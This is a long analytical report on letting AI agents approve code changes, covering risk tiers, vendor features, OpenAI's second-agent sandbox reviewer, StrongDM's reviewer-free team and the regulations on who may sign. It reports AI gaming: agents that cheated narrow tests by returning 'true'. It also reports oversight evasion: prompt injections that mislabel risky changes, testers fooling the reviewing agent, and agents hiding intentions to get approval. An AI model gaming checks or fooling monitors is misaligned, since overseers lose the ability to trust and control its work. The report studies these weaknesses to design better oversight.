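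This helps explain RADAR's exclusions. A company has most reason to fear fraud in code that feeds financial reports, and Adams and colleagues exclude that code from automatic approval however safe a change appears. RADAR also scores each change separately, so an author could split a harmful change into several that are each harmless alone. A rule like Intercom's, which asks engineers to split large changes, would make this look like good practice.

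If a language model sorts the changes, an attacker can also try to manipulate it. Vercel removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, gives the model no tools, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. But Vercel understates the danger when it describes the worst outcome of a successful attack as one low-risk change getting automatic approval, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk. The rules on code owners and file counts would still apply, but a small change to an unprotected file could get through. Vercel's model also defaults to the low-risk label when it finds no evidence of risk, which seems inconsistent with the company's stated preference for false alarms over misses.

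A list of file paths always gives the same change the same label, and no argument can alter that label. But the list doesn't account for what the code does, so a change that removes a permission check is labelled low-risk if Mirage hasn't listed the file. Miro, which makes online whiteboards, uses both path rules and an AI reviewer, and gives each change the higher of the two risk ratings, according to VirtusLab, a software consultancy. The AI can therefore raise the path-based rating but never lower it, so fooling the model doesn't help an attacker who changes a file on a listed path.

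### Who may move the line

Whoever sets the tiers decides in advance which changes can merge without a person. Meta raised its limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. At a company that produces 10,000 changes a day, the same move would let another 2,500 a day clear the risk score. A single approval by an engineer affects far fewer changes, so the power to edit the rules is itself signing authority, and probably the largest share of it in the system. By this position's own reasoning, changes to the tiers should be in the highest-risk tier and require a human signature.

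Mirage follows that reasoning by putting the script that classifies changes on its high-risk list, so an AI reviewer can't approve an edit that would widen its own authority.

Each organisation within Meta sets its risk-score limits and decides which automated sources to allow and whether people's changes may merge before a colleague reviews them. One has set such a loose limit for automated changes that it effectively skips the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer. Adams and colleagues present these separate settings as a way to suit different appetites for risk, but they don't explain who within an organisation may change them or whether anyone else has to agree. An organisation with a long queue of unreviewed changes has the most to gain from a looser limit. Across Meta, 26.31% of people's changes pass RADAR's first round of checks, even though the default limit admits only the safest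 5%. Either many organisations have loosened that limit, or the figure leaves out changes that failed at an earlier stage.

Anthropic's product keeps the tier rules in a file in the customer's repository. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the system reads the version of that file already on the default branch and applies the strictest matching rule. A pull request therefore can't loosen the rules that apply to it. Anyone who can merge a policy file into that branch can turn the system on, and an owner of the customer's Claude organisation can switch it off everywhere.

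The documentation describes the gaps that a careless policy can leave. The check doesn't block anything until an administrator makes it required in GitHub. The author can count toward the number of people a rule requires, so a rule that requires one person may involve nobody else. If a rule requires no people, a change written by a bot can merge before any person has seen it. A rule can also let Claude approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because permission to approve doesn't by itself start a review. A team that adopts the product would need its rule for the policy file to require someone other than the author.

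Tiers can also shift without anyone editing a rule. If a language model sorts the changes, its prompt and the choice of model are part of the rule. Vercel spent about three weeks revising its prompt before it trusted the labels. Engineers can still report labels they think are wrong, and the company may add those cases to its tests. Vercel worked with its head of governance, risk and compliance on the original framework, but it doesn't say who must approve later edits to the prompt. At Intercom, engineers' feedback continually changes the guidance that its reviewing agents follow. Even if each adjustment is sensible, the low-risk class could grow without anyone deciding that it should, a worry claudenews raises about the Claude Code team.

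According to paddo, that team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. This guards against failures the team has already seen, but the reviewer could still get worse at catching new kinds.

A company could also make it harder to loosen review than to tighten it. Miro already lets its AI reviewer make the rating of a single change stricter but not looser, and Lee and Lee's design sends drafts that might loosen a data-sharing rule to two approvers. Similarly, an agent could move a class of changes up to the human-review tier by itself, but two people would have to sign to move a class down.

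## The case for letting AI reviewers approve changes by default

With risk tiers, a kind of change has to earn an exemption from human review, as Meta's runbooks do by going 60 days without an incident. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH, a university in Stockholm, argues instead in *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) that an agent's approval is enough for most changes and that "requiring more is waste". The paper reports no new experiment and bases its argument on earlier studies.

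### The argument

Monperrus draws on a 2013 study at Microsoft for the four purposes of code review, which are finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. He argues that agents can serve all four more cheaply than people can. A human reviewer reads the diff, whereas an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function the change touches, then write a fix and test it. Agents can enforce naming and other conventions that fixed rules miss. They can also explain each change and update the documentation as it merges, which he considers a more reliable way to spread knowledge than a busy colleague's comments.

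The argument is weakest on team awareness. Monperrus never explains how agents would provide it. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and need pair programming and mentoring to replace them, which would use up some of the time saved. The Claude Code team seems to have lowered its expectations for team awareness. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code.

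Monperrus then argues that requiring people to approve agents' code only appears to provide assurance. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines containing an error that nobody would see without running the tests or tracing the data through the program. The reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass. How closely reviewers read needs separate evidence. The queue also grows as agents write faster. Wang reports that changes to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a reviewer could handle 20 a day, 30,000 would take 1,500 full-time reviewers. Having people review every change would be unaffordable at that volume, though individual reviews could still be useful.

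His last premise is that human review of routine changes now costs more than it saves. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, and those who submit changes often wait more than a day for comments. Once an AI reviewer has checked a change, a person adds value only by catching what the AI missed. If the AI catches 90% of faults and a person catches half of the rest, human review of the database migration, with its expected harm of $1,000, saves $50. That is the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Monperrus says the crossover "has already been reached", but his claim depends on both catch rates, and he gives no figure for either.

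The proposal is milder than the paper's title suggests. Humans would still approve high-risk changes, novel architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

### A different default

Even with exceptions that broad, Monperrus's scheme, which like risk tiers sends some changes to people and the rest to agents, treats a change that nobody has classified differently. Meta's RADAR sends such a change to a person unless it passes every stage. Under Monperrus's scheme, an agent approves it unless the agent is unsure or the change crosses a stated risk threshold. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a colleague's signature, who has to say what the danger is, whereas at Meta whoever wants to skip human review has to show that the change is safe.

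Monperrus counts updates to dependencies, the outside code that a program relies on, as routine. Mirage has an otherwise similar scheme but reserves these updates for a person.

The default matters most for files that a team forgot to list. In *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?*, Daine Mawer (2026) objects that the permissive starter policy for Anthropic's product leaves the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. Mawer would let classifiers add human reviewers but never remove them.

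### What the premises rest on

Little of Monperrus's evidence measures the thing at issue, which is how often an agent would approve a bad change.

| Premise | Main evidence he cites | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review as well as people | Studies of AI review from 2022 and 2023 | Measured review performance |
| Agents understand code well enough to replace reviewers | Tests of fixing bugs and solving programming problems, up to 2025 | Coding benchmarks |
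| Agents find security flaws | Vulnerability benchmarks and a trial of simulated attacks, mostly from 2025 | Security tests |
| Agents spread knowledge | None | Assertion |
| Human approval of agents' code gives no real assurance | A Microsoft paper from 2015 | Pre-2025 study |
| Human review costs more than it saves | Studies of review time and delay, 2016 to 2018 | Pre-2025 studies |

The studies of AI review tested models older than today's coding agents, so they probably understate what agents can do now. Monperrus reports that the best score on SWE-bench, the main coding benchmark, rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. SWE-bench gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and runs each project's tests on their fixes. A high score therefore shows that an agent can repair a fault it has been told about, but a reviewer has to find faults without a bug report, often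 in changes that pass their tests.

The claim about false assurance has the weakest support. Monperrus writes that reviews of agents' code turn into rubber stamps, but cites the 2015 paper, which came out years before agents wrote code.

Newer figures partly support him. InfoQ (2026) reported that after Anthropic adopted its AI reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to a summary by daily.dev. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole repository and run code. But a low rate of false alarms doesn't measure missed faults, which are the main way a signer does harm. Even false alarms are hard to count. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* says that it is very hard, even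 for experienced engineers, to judge whether a review comment is correct.

Monperrus also calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Anthropic's take about 20 minutes on average, which is still much faster than waiting a day for a colleague. InfoQ describes one Claude Code pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An Anthropic review costs $15 to $25, as much as 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so it's good value for a large change but probably a waste for a spelling fix.

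According to Wang, the Claude Code team tries to reduce human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. If those rise, the team concludes that it has only moved people's work from reviewing to repairing. This test is a better basis for removing human signatures than a general claim about capability, though it counts only the faults that somebody notices.

### Copilot's approvals

In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to stop GitHub Actions, its service for running scripts, from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise meet the approval requirement without anyone else reviewing the change (GitHub, 2022). It left these approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing setups.

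Copilot's approvals, a public preview, are off by default. GitHub gives administrators control at three levels:

- For an enterprise, they can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organisation within it decide.
- For an organisation, they can turn approvals on for every repository, for chosen ones or for none, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators.
- For a repository, they can turn approvals on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

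Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, gives the example of a team that lets Copilot approve changes to documentation and test data but requires people to approve changes to authentication and payments. That team would be using risk tiers. A team that let Copilot approve changes to every path would be close to Monperrus's default, or would go further if it made no exceptions. In either case, new commits cancel Copilot's approval, and someone has to request another review to get a new one.

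Smith reports that in late August GitHub removed a limit of 300 files and 20,000 lines on Copilot's reviews and extended the reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub's announcement of the approval feature doesn't exclude those pull requests, so Copilot may be able to approve changes that Copilot wrote.

Other vendors are similarly cautious. cubic, a smaller seller of AI review, also leaves automatic approval off and offers a "shadow mode" for testing it before any approval counts. Anthropic offers an "observe mode", which shows what a team's policy would decide without enforcing it. It also separates repair from approval within its product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), the agent that repairs pull requests is designed not to approve or merge them.

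### A second agent at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI applies the idea to single actions instead of pull requests. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files. It must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as reaching a blocked website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

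The second agent sees the request and a condensed record of the session, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. If it refuses, it gives its reasons, and Codex instructs the first agent not to seek the same result another way. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the turn. A user can override a refusal for one retry, but the second agent also reviews the retry and can refuse again if the policy forbids an override.

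*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of adding a second agent as reviewer, using 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of these inside the sandbox, where no review applies. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Without the second agent, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times.

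An approval rate of 99% could mean that the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was lax. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, so it mostly shows agreement with those users, who may not have been paying much attention. (Claude Code users approve 93% of such prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).)

Tests with known answers are more useful. The second agent refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an overeager agent tried to do something harmful, such as weakening security or destroying data. It also refused 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code or send data out, and 90.2% of prompt injections of all types, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the misses minor. If agents made 72,000 requests and one in 1,000 was a harmful overeager action, the second agent would approve about seven of the 72 harmful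 requests.

Whether a reviewer that misses one harmful action in ten is acceptable depends on the alternative. Some Codex users had switched off the restrictions, and a sizable minority at OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python". The reviewer is a clear improvement on that, but perhaps not on a careful colleague. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewing agent into approving commands, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless. They also say the system offers no deterministic guarantee, which is hard to reconcile with Monperrus's description of AI review.

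### A company with no human reviewers

StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, has published the most complete rejection of human review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that people must not write or review code on the team he and two colleagues founded in July 2025. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, describes a team in which nobody looks at the code the agents produce. According to StrongDM, people instead specify what they want and correct the system as a whole.

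McCarthy, the company's technology chief, says the team replaced review with scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. Early on, the team used narrow tests, but agents cheated by writing code that always returned "true". The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that an agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. This is a new form of separation of duties, between the agent that writes the code and whoever controls the scenarios. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, then estimates "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. This average can hide a rare disaster, because software that wiped a customer's data once in 10,000 runs could still score 99.99%.

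McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, defect rates or incident counts, and doesn't say who checks the scenarios or authorises a release. The only cost figure he gives is a target of spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Over 250 working days, that is at least $250,000 per engineer, which covers both writing and checking. StrongDM shows that a company can work this way, but gives outsiders no way to judge how safe the results are.

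### False approvals and missing accountability

Monperrus accepts that a model may silently approve a faulty change where an unsure colleague would usually speak up. He proposes having several agents review each change and requiring all of them to agree. If each misses 10% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, three agents together miss only 0.1%. Their misses may well be related, however. In one developer's logs, paddo reports, a second model found serious bugs in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed. Requiring unanimity also delays sound changes. If each agent independently objects to 5% of them, three together hold up about 14%, and somebody has to sort those out.

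He would also train AI reviewers to say "I don't know" and pass the change to a person. That helps only if a reviewer can tell when it is likely to be wrong. He has no comparable answer for instructions planted in the code, and acknowledges that no complete defence against them exists.

On accountability, Monperrus grants that law and company rules assume a named person made the decision. He replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and in monitoring after release, not in pull requests, and that organisations can govern an AI reviewer as they govern other automated gates. When a test suite misses a bug, for example, the team that maintains the suite can answer for it. This argument is reasonable for ordinary faults but less convincing for one of his own examples, a change that collects data users reasonably expect to stay private, because monitoring would find the harm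 only after it had begun.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach reverses how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Monperrus keeps a named person for regulated code, but McCarthy's two rules contain no such exception, even though StrongDM's customers rely on its software for security.

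## Do laws and standards require the signer to be a person?

The scope of Monperrus's exception for regulated code depends on the rules that apply. Some laws and standards require a person to approve the change, others require only approval by a second party, and several let the organisation choose the approver.

Few of these laws and standards use "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. Most refer to "individuals" or "personnel", and many date from a time when only people could approve anything. That wording is weaker evidence that an agent may not sign than a rule whose drafters considered machines and still required a human.

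### Rules that require a person

Medicines regulators have some of the strictest rules. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts an electronic signature in place of a handwritten one. The eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), which gives the current text, requires each signature to be "unique to one individual" and requires a company to verify that individual's identity before issuing it. The company must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

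The word "individual" matters because Part 11 takes its definitions from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in which a "person" can be a company. An agent therefore can't have a signature of its own. An agent that signed with a manager's credentials would almost certainly break the rule, because only a signature's "genuine owners" may use it. A lawyer might still argue that a manager may authorise an agent to sign for them, because the definition of an electronic signature includes marks "authorized by an individual".

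Part 11 governs how people sign the records that other FDA rules require them to sign. A drug's master production record, which lists the ingredients and steps for every batch, needs a signature from the person who prepares it and another from a second person who checks it independently. An agent could draft the record, but two people would still have to sign it. Part 11 also requires the company to validate the software that stores the record and keep a history of changes to the software's documentation, but it doesn't specify a signer for changes to the code.

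FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, applies the agency's manufacturing rules to a Michigan drug maker that used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. When inspectors told the company that it had never validated its production process, which the law requires, it replied that it hadn't known of the requirement, because the agent had never mentioned it. If the company resumes production, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces for this work.

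The regulations that the letter cites make a quality unit responsible for these approvals and don't contain the word "human". The FDA evidently assumes that people make the unit's decisions. The letter is good evidence of how the FDA would treat another manufacturer that let an agent approve its procedures. However, a warning letter to one company isn't a general rule, and this company had also released products without testing them for microbes.

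The European Union reserves the certification of medicine batches for people but is more flexible about system changes and data checks. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) covers computerised systems in medicines manufacturing. If a company records the release of a batch on such a system, the system must allow "only Qualified Persons" to certify the batch and must identify who did. A Qualified Person has the training and experience that EU medicines law requires. Changes to the system itself need only be controlled and follow "a defined procedure". When staff enter critical data by hand, a second operator or "validated electronic means" can provide the additional check.

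Annex 11 would therefore not rule out letting an agent approve updates to a tablet press's software, although the agent could not release the tablets. The manufacturer would have to show that replacing a human approver had not weakened quality control or increased the overall risk. Regulators are revising the annex, and by April the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*).

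*Annex 22*, a companion text on AI that the medicines inspectors' body PIC/S put out for consultation in July 2025, would be much more restrictive. It covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it excludes large language models from critical uses (those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity). The draft would very probably ban an agent from approving changes to a sterilisation program. In less critical work, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that a language model's output suited its purpose.

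If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft also requires it to monitor how consistently that person performs. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, illustrates the need for this with a client's AI tool, which rated the seriousness of manufacturing faults for a quality team to approve. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it rated every fault at a packaging site as medium or low, although some should have been rated high. The team approved every rating, and nobody noticed the error until a review compared several months of ratings.

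Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, though the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said it expected a final version by the end of the year. The final version may not keep the ban on language models. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) reports that consultation responses suggested support for allowing them, and that the agency held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July. Among other things, EMA asked experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

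The EU's AI Act has a broader requirement for human involvement, but it concerns oversight more than signatures. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they do not have to approve each output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a human signature in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act's explanatory notes, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two. The system therefore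 can't confirm its own match, but the two people don't both have to be independent of the search.

These obligations are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will probably not apply to most agents that approve software changes, because the Act's high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. It might apply to an agent that served as a safety component of an electricity grid.

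Software developers have written two rules of their own that require people. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering. Manji notes that SLSA's draft rules for source code require two "trusted persons" to agree to each change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. It puts trusted robots in a separate category, and they do not count towards the two.

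Under this rule, when an engineer submits a change, the engineer and one reviewer make up the two trusted persons. An agent doesn't count as a trusted person, so two people must review a change that it submits under its own identity. If an engineer submits the agent's work as their own, only one reviewer is needed, which gives a busy team a reason to hide the agent's part.

The other rule is in the Linux kernel documentation, where *AI Coding Assistants* says that agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". A person who adds a Signed-off-by line to the end of a commit message certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin. This means they certify that they wrote the change and may submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence permits this, or that they received it from someone who certified the same. They also agree that the project may keep a public record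 of the contribution.

The line therefore certifies where a change came from, not that the change is correct. It also does not separate duties, because the author of a change signs off on it first and each maintainer who passes it on adds another line. The documentation partly makes up for these limits by making the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole. An assistant that finds a bug must, with rare exceptions, also write a fix, but only a person may send anything.

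It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who insisted on human accountability for every patch. They were less firm about disclosure. In September 2026 the Linux kernel documentation still had an instruction to mark AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" line, but it was gone by 5 November. A later reader can find out who is accountable for a change, but not necessarily whether AI helped write it.

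### Rules that require a second party

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds businesses that handle card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, requires a company to review its own software for security faults before release. The review can be manual, automated or both.

"Individuals other than the originating code author" must carry out any manual review, and management must approve the result. Any individual who is formally accountable for releases and neither wrote nor reviewed the code counts as management. A manual review therefore involves three parties, and at least the reviewer and the approver must be people. These conditions don't apply to automated reviews. For both kinds of review, a separate rule on changes to live systems requires documented approval by "authorized parties", which the standard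 doesn't explicitly limit to humans.

The card standard's rule allowing automated review was probably written with code scanners in mind. An AI reviewer is also automated, but it makes judgements that used to need a colleague. Whether a review is labelled automated now determines whether anyone other than the author has to look at the code, and that is an important decision to base on a label.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. Its control AC-5 requires an organisation to choose which "duties of individuals" to separate and to set access rights to match. An agency that chooses to separate writing code from approving it must then work out whether giving one of those duties to an AI agent counts as separating them.

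Control CM-5 requires restrictions on who can change a system. NIST's explanation refers to "qualified and authorized individuals", but the control's text doesn't. The catalogue's general definition of a user includes a program acting on behalf of an individual, so an agent can hold access rights under CM-5. Dual authorisation, an optional extension to CM-5, is stricter. As NIST explains it, two qualified individuals must approve and carry out a change, and both are accountable for it. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all omit this extension, so it applies only where an organisation chooses it.

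EU financial firms have been subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. Its detailed rules on change management require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. A function is a part of the organisation, such as a development team or a risk department, and can include both people and software. An agent's independence therefore depends largely on who controls it. If the developers can rewrite an approving agent's instructions, the agent is hardly independent of them, even if it has its own account and runs on another company's model. An agent controlled by the risk department would have a better claim to independence.

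### Rules that leave the approver open

NIST's control CM-3 requires an organisation to review each proposed change that the control covers, approve or reject it after considering its effects on security and privacy, and record the decision. CM-3 doesn't specify who decides, but it does require the organisation to name a body, such as a committee, to oversee the process. For moderate- and high-impact systems, that body must include security and privacy representatives. People would therefore supervise the process even if an agent approved the individual changes. In August 2025 NIST proposed versions of its catalogue of controls adapted to AI, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents.

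SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data. Its criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji points out that this doesn't require review by two people. Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the change's author as its evidence for the criterion. The accountant examines whether the company's controls meet the criterion and whether the company operated them as described. Another SOC 2 criterion requires companies to consider segregation of duties when they grant access, but it doesn't specify between whom either.

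The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of US listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts reliable. Chief executives and finance chiefs must also personally certify the company's reports. Only a person can give this certification, but it covers the accounts and the controls as a whole. It does not cover each change to the software that produces the accounts, and the Act contains no rule on code review.

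Secondary guidance is often stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Control 2.8* (2026), part of an unofficial framework for financial firms that deploy AI agents, cites the Act as a source for separation of duties. It requires four different parties to create, review, approve and deploy agents that deal with customers. Companies may well adopt such rules because they are easy to defend to an auditor, but a company that breaks one hasn't necessarily broken the Act.

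The auditors' own standard, AS 2201, is harder to apply to agents. It requires auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it effectively. It also recognises controls that software performs entirely, and lets auditors rely on earlier tests of them if the software hasn't changed. An AI reviewer fits neither description well, because it isn't a person and it may give different answers to the same question or change when its supplier updates the model. The auditor has to decide which to use, and the choice affects what evidence the company needs.

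Financial regulators have begun to address agents in general terms. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, listed agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk in its oversight report for 2026. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved, which leaves them to decide whether to require one for code approval.

### An agent's change to a payments system

Suppose a listed US company processes card payments for shops and has a licensed subsidiary in the EU. An agent writes a change to the code that calculates refunds. A second agent, which uses its own account and a different model, checks the change for security faults and approves it. A script then merges and deploys it. No person looks at the change, but a manager has signed a policy that allows the second agent to approve changes of this kind.

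| Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA's two-person rule, if the company claims to meet it | Breached | No trusted person agreed to the change |
| NIST dual authorisation, if the company has chosen it | Breached | It needs two qualified individuals |
| PCI DSS code review | Satisfied, if this counts as an automated review | The second agent looked for security faults before release |
| PCI DSS change approval | Left to the assessor | An agent may or may not be an "authorized party" |
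| NIST CM-3 | Probably satisfied | The policy names the approver, if the agent also weighs security and privacy effects and records its decision |
| NIST AC-5 | Left to the assessor | It depends on which duties the company chose to separate |
| DORA | Left to the supervisor | It depends on who controls the second agent |
| SOC 2 CC8.1 | Left to the auditor | It depends on the control the company described |
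| Financial reporting controls | Left to the auditor | Refunds affect the accounts, but no rule names a signer for the code |

The medicines rules, Article 14 and the kernel's rule don't apply to this change. The two clear breaches are of requirements the company chose to adopt. The legal and contractual obligations in the table mostly depend on how the company has described its own process and whether someone else accepts that description.

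Compliance with the card standard could depend on how the company's procedures describe the second agent's work. If they call it a manual code review, the change breaks the rule twice, because no individual reviewed it and no manager approved the result. If they call it automated, those conditions don't apply. The company would still need approval from an authorised party, and might argue that the manager gave it in advance through the policy. An assessor could reasonably object that the manager approved a category of changes and never saw this one.

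The SOC 2 result depends even more on how the company described its control. If it told its auditor that a second engineer approves every change, the agent's approval doesn't match the stated control, although CC8.1 would allow a different control. Rewriting the description would remove that mismatch, but the auditor could still conclude that approval by an agent doesn't control the risk. The company would face the same question for its financial accounts, where there is no standard answer. Meta avoided that question by excluding code in scope for Sarbanes-Oxley audits from RADAR's automatic approvals.

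Adding one human signature would help less if the signer is the engineer who told the first agent to write the change. Read literally, the card standard lets that engineer review the code because the engineer isn't the "originating code author", though management would still have to approve the result. GitHub's rule for its own coding agent wouldn't count the engineer's approval, and SLSA would still require another person. In the safest arrangement, two people who didn't direct the agent would examine the change, one as its reviewer and the other as the manager accountable for the release. That would meet SLSA's two-person rule and the card standard's conditions for manual review, and give the auditors a form of approval they already know how to assess.

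## How much does a human signature check?

A signer can catch faults only if they have time to look. Wang reports 30,000 changes a day to Anthropic's main repository in September 2026. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours a day, or 5,000 engineers each reviewing for about an hour. In May, when there were about 2,500 changes a day, it would have taken about 417 hours. If review time had stayed at 417 hours a day, each change in September would have got 50 seconds.

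Ten minutes per change is an assumption. At one minute per change, the total falls to 500 hours, which a large company could supply, but a signer can read only a very small change in a minute.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company under milder pressure. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

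| Share of pull requests with | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer's output of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month, while their approvals without comment, which left no sign that they had read the change, roughly doubled.

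The share of reverts did not rise. Perhaps the missing comments had prevented few of the faults that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. Either explanation weakens the case for relying on a person to catch them. But He and colleagues warn that reverts are a poor measure of quality, because they miss many defects and don't show whether the code is gradually becoming harder to maintain.

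### What the public record shows

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61% and only AI review for 23%. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%, which is a minimum because the study counted an approval without comment as no review.

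In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, a person visibly took part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people, so the low figure is weaker evidence about agents than it seems. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work. A person who gives such an instruction is directing the work, and is closer to being its author than its signer.

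Chung examined pull requests from the same public collection, mostly from mid-2025. Automated accounts merged only 54, or 0.24% of all merged pull requests, and a person had already reviewed 33 of those. People often merged without a recorded review. About three quarters of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools went straight from writing to merging, whereas 90% of Copilot's entered review. Some of this difference probably reflects the repositories' rules.

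Where people did leave a recorded review, a longer discussion doesn't necessarily mean they took more care. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of exchange when people reviewed AI-written code. The average for human-written code was 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. Agents also prolong conversations by answering comments, which could account for the increase even if people read the code no more closely.

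### Approving more with practice

If reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals, their approval rate should rise with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate* on 400 people from the same collection who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written work in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

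Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. All four main agents received updates in 2025. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments, so either better code or habituation could explain the fall in comments. Copilot is also the only agent whose increase is clearly distinguishable from zero, which fits an improvement in Copilot about as well as it fits habituation.

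*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of the same data, finds the same rise and links it more to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. Because it uses the same data, it does not independently confirm the rise. Each reviewer also gains experience as time passes, which makes the effects of experience and date hard to separate.

### What reviewers report about themselves

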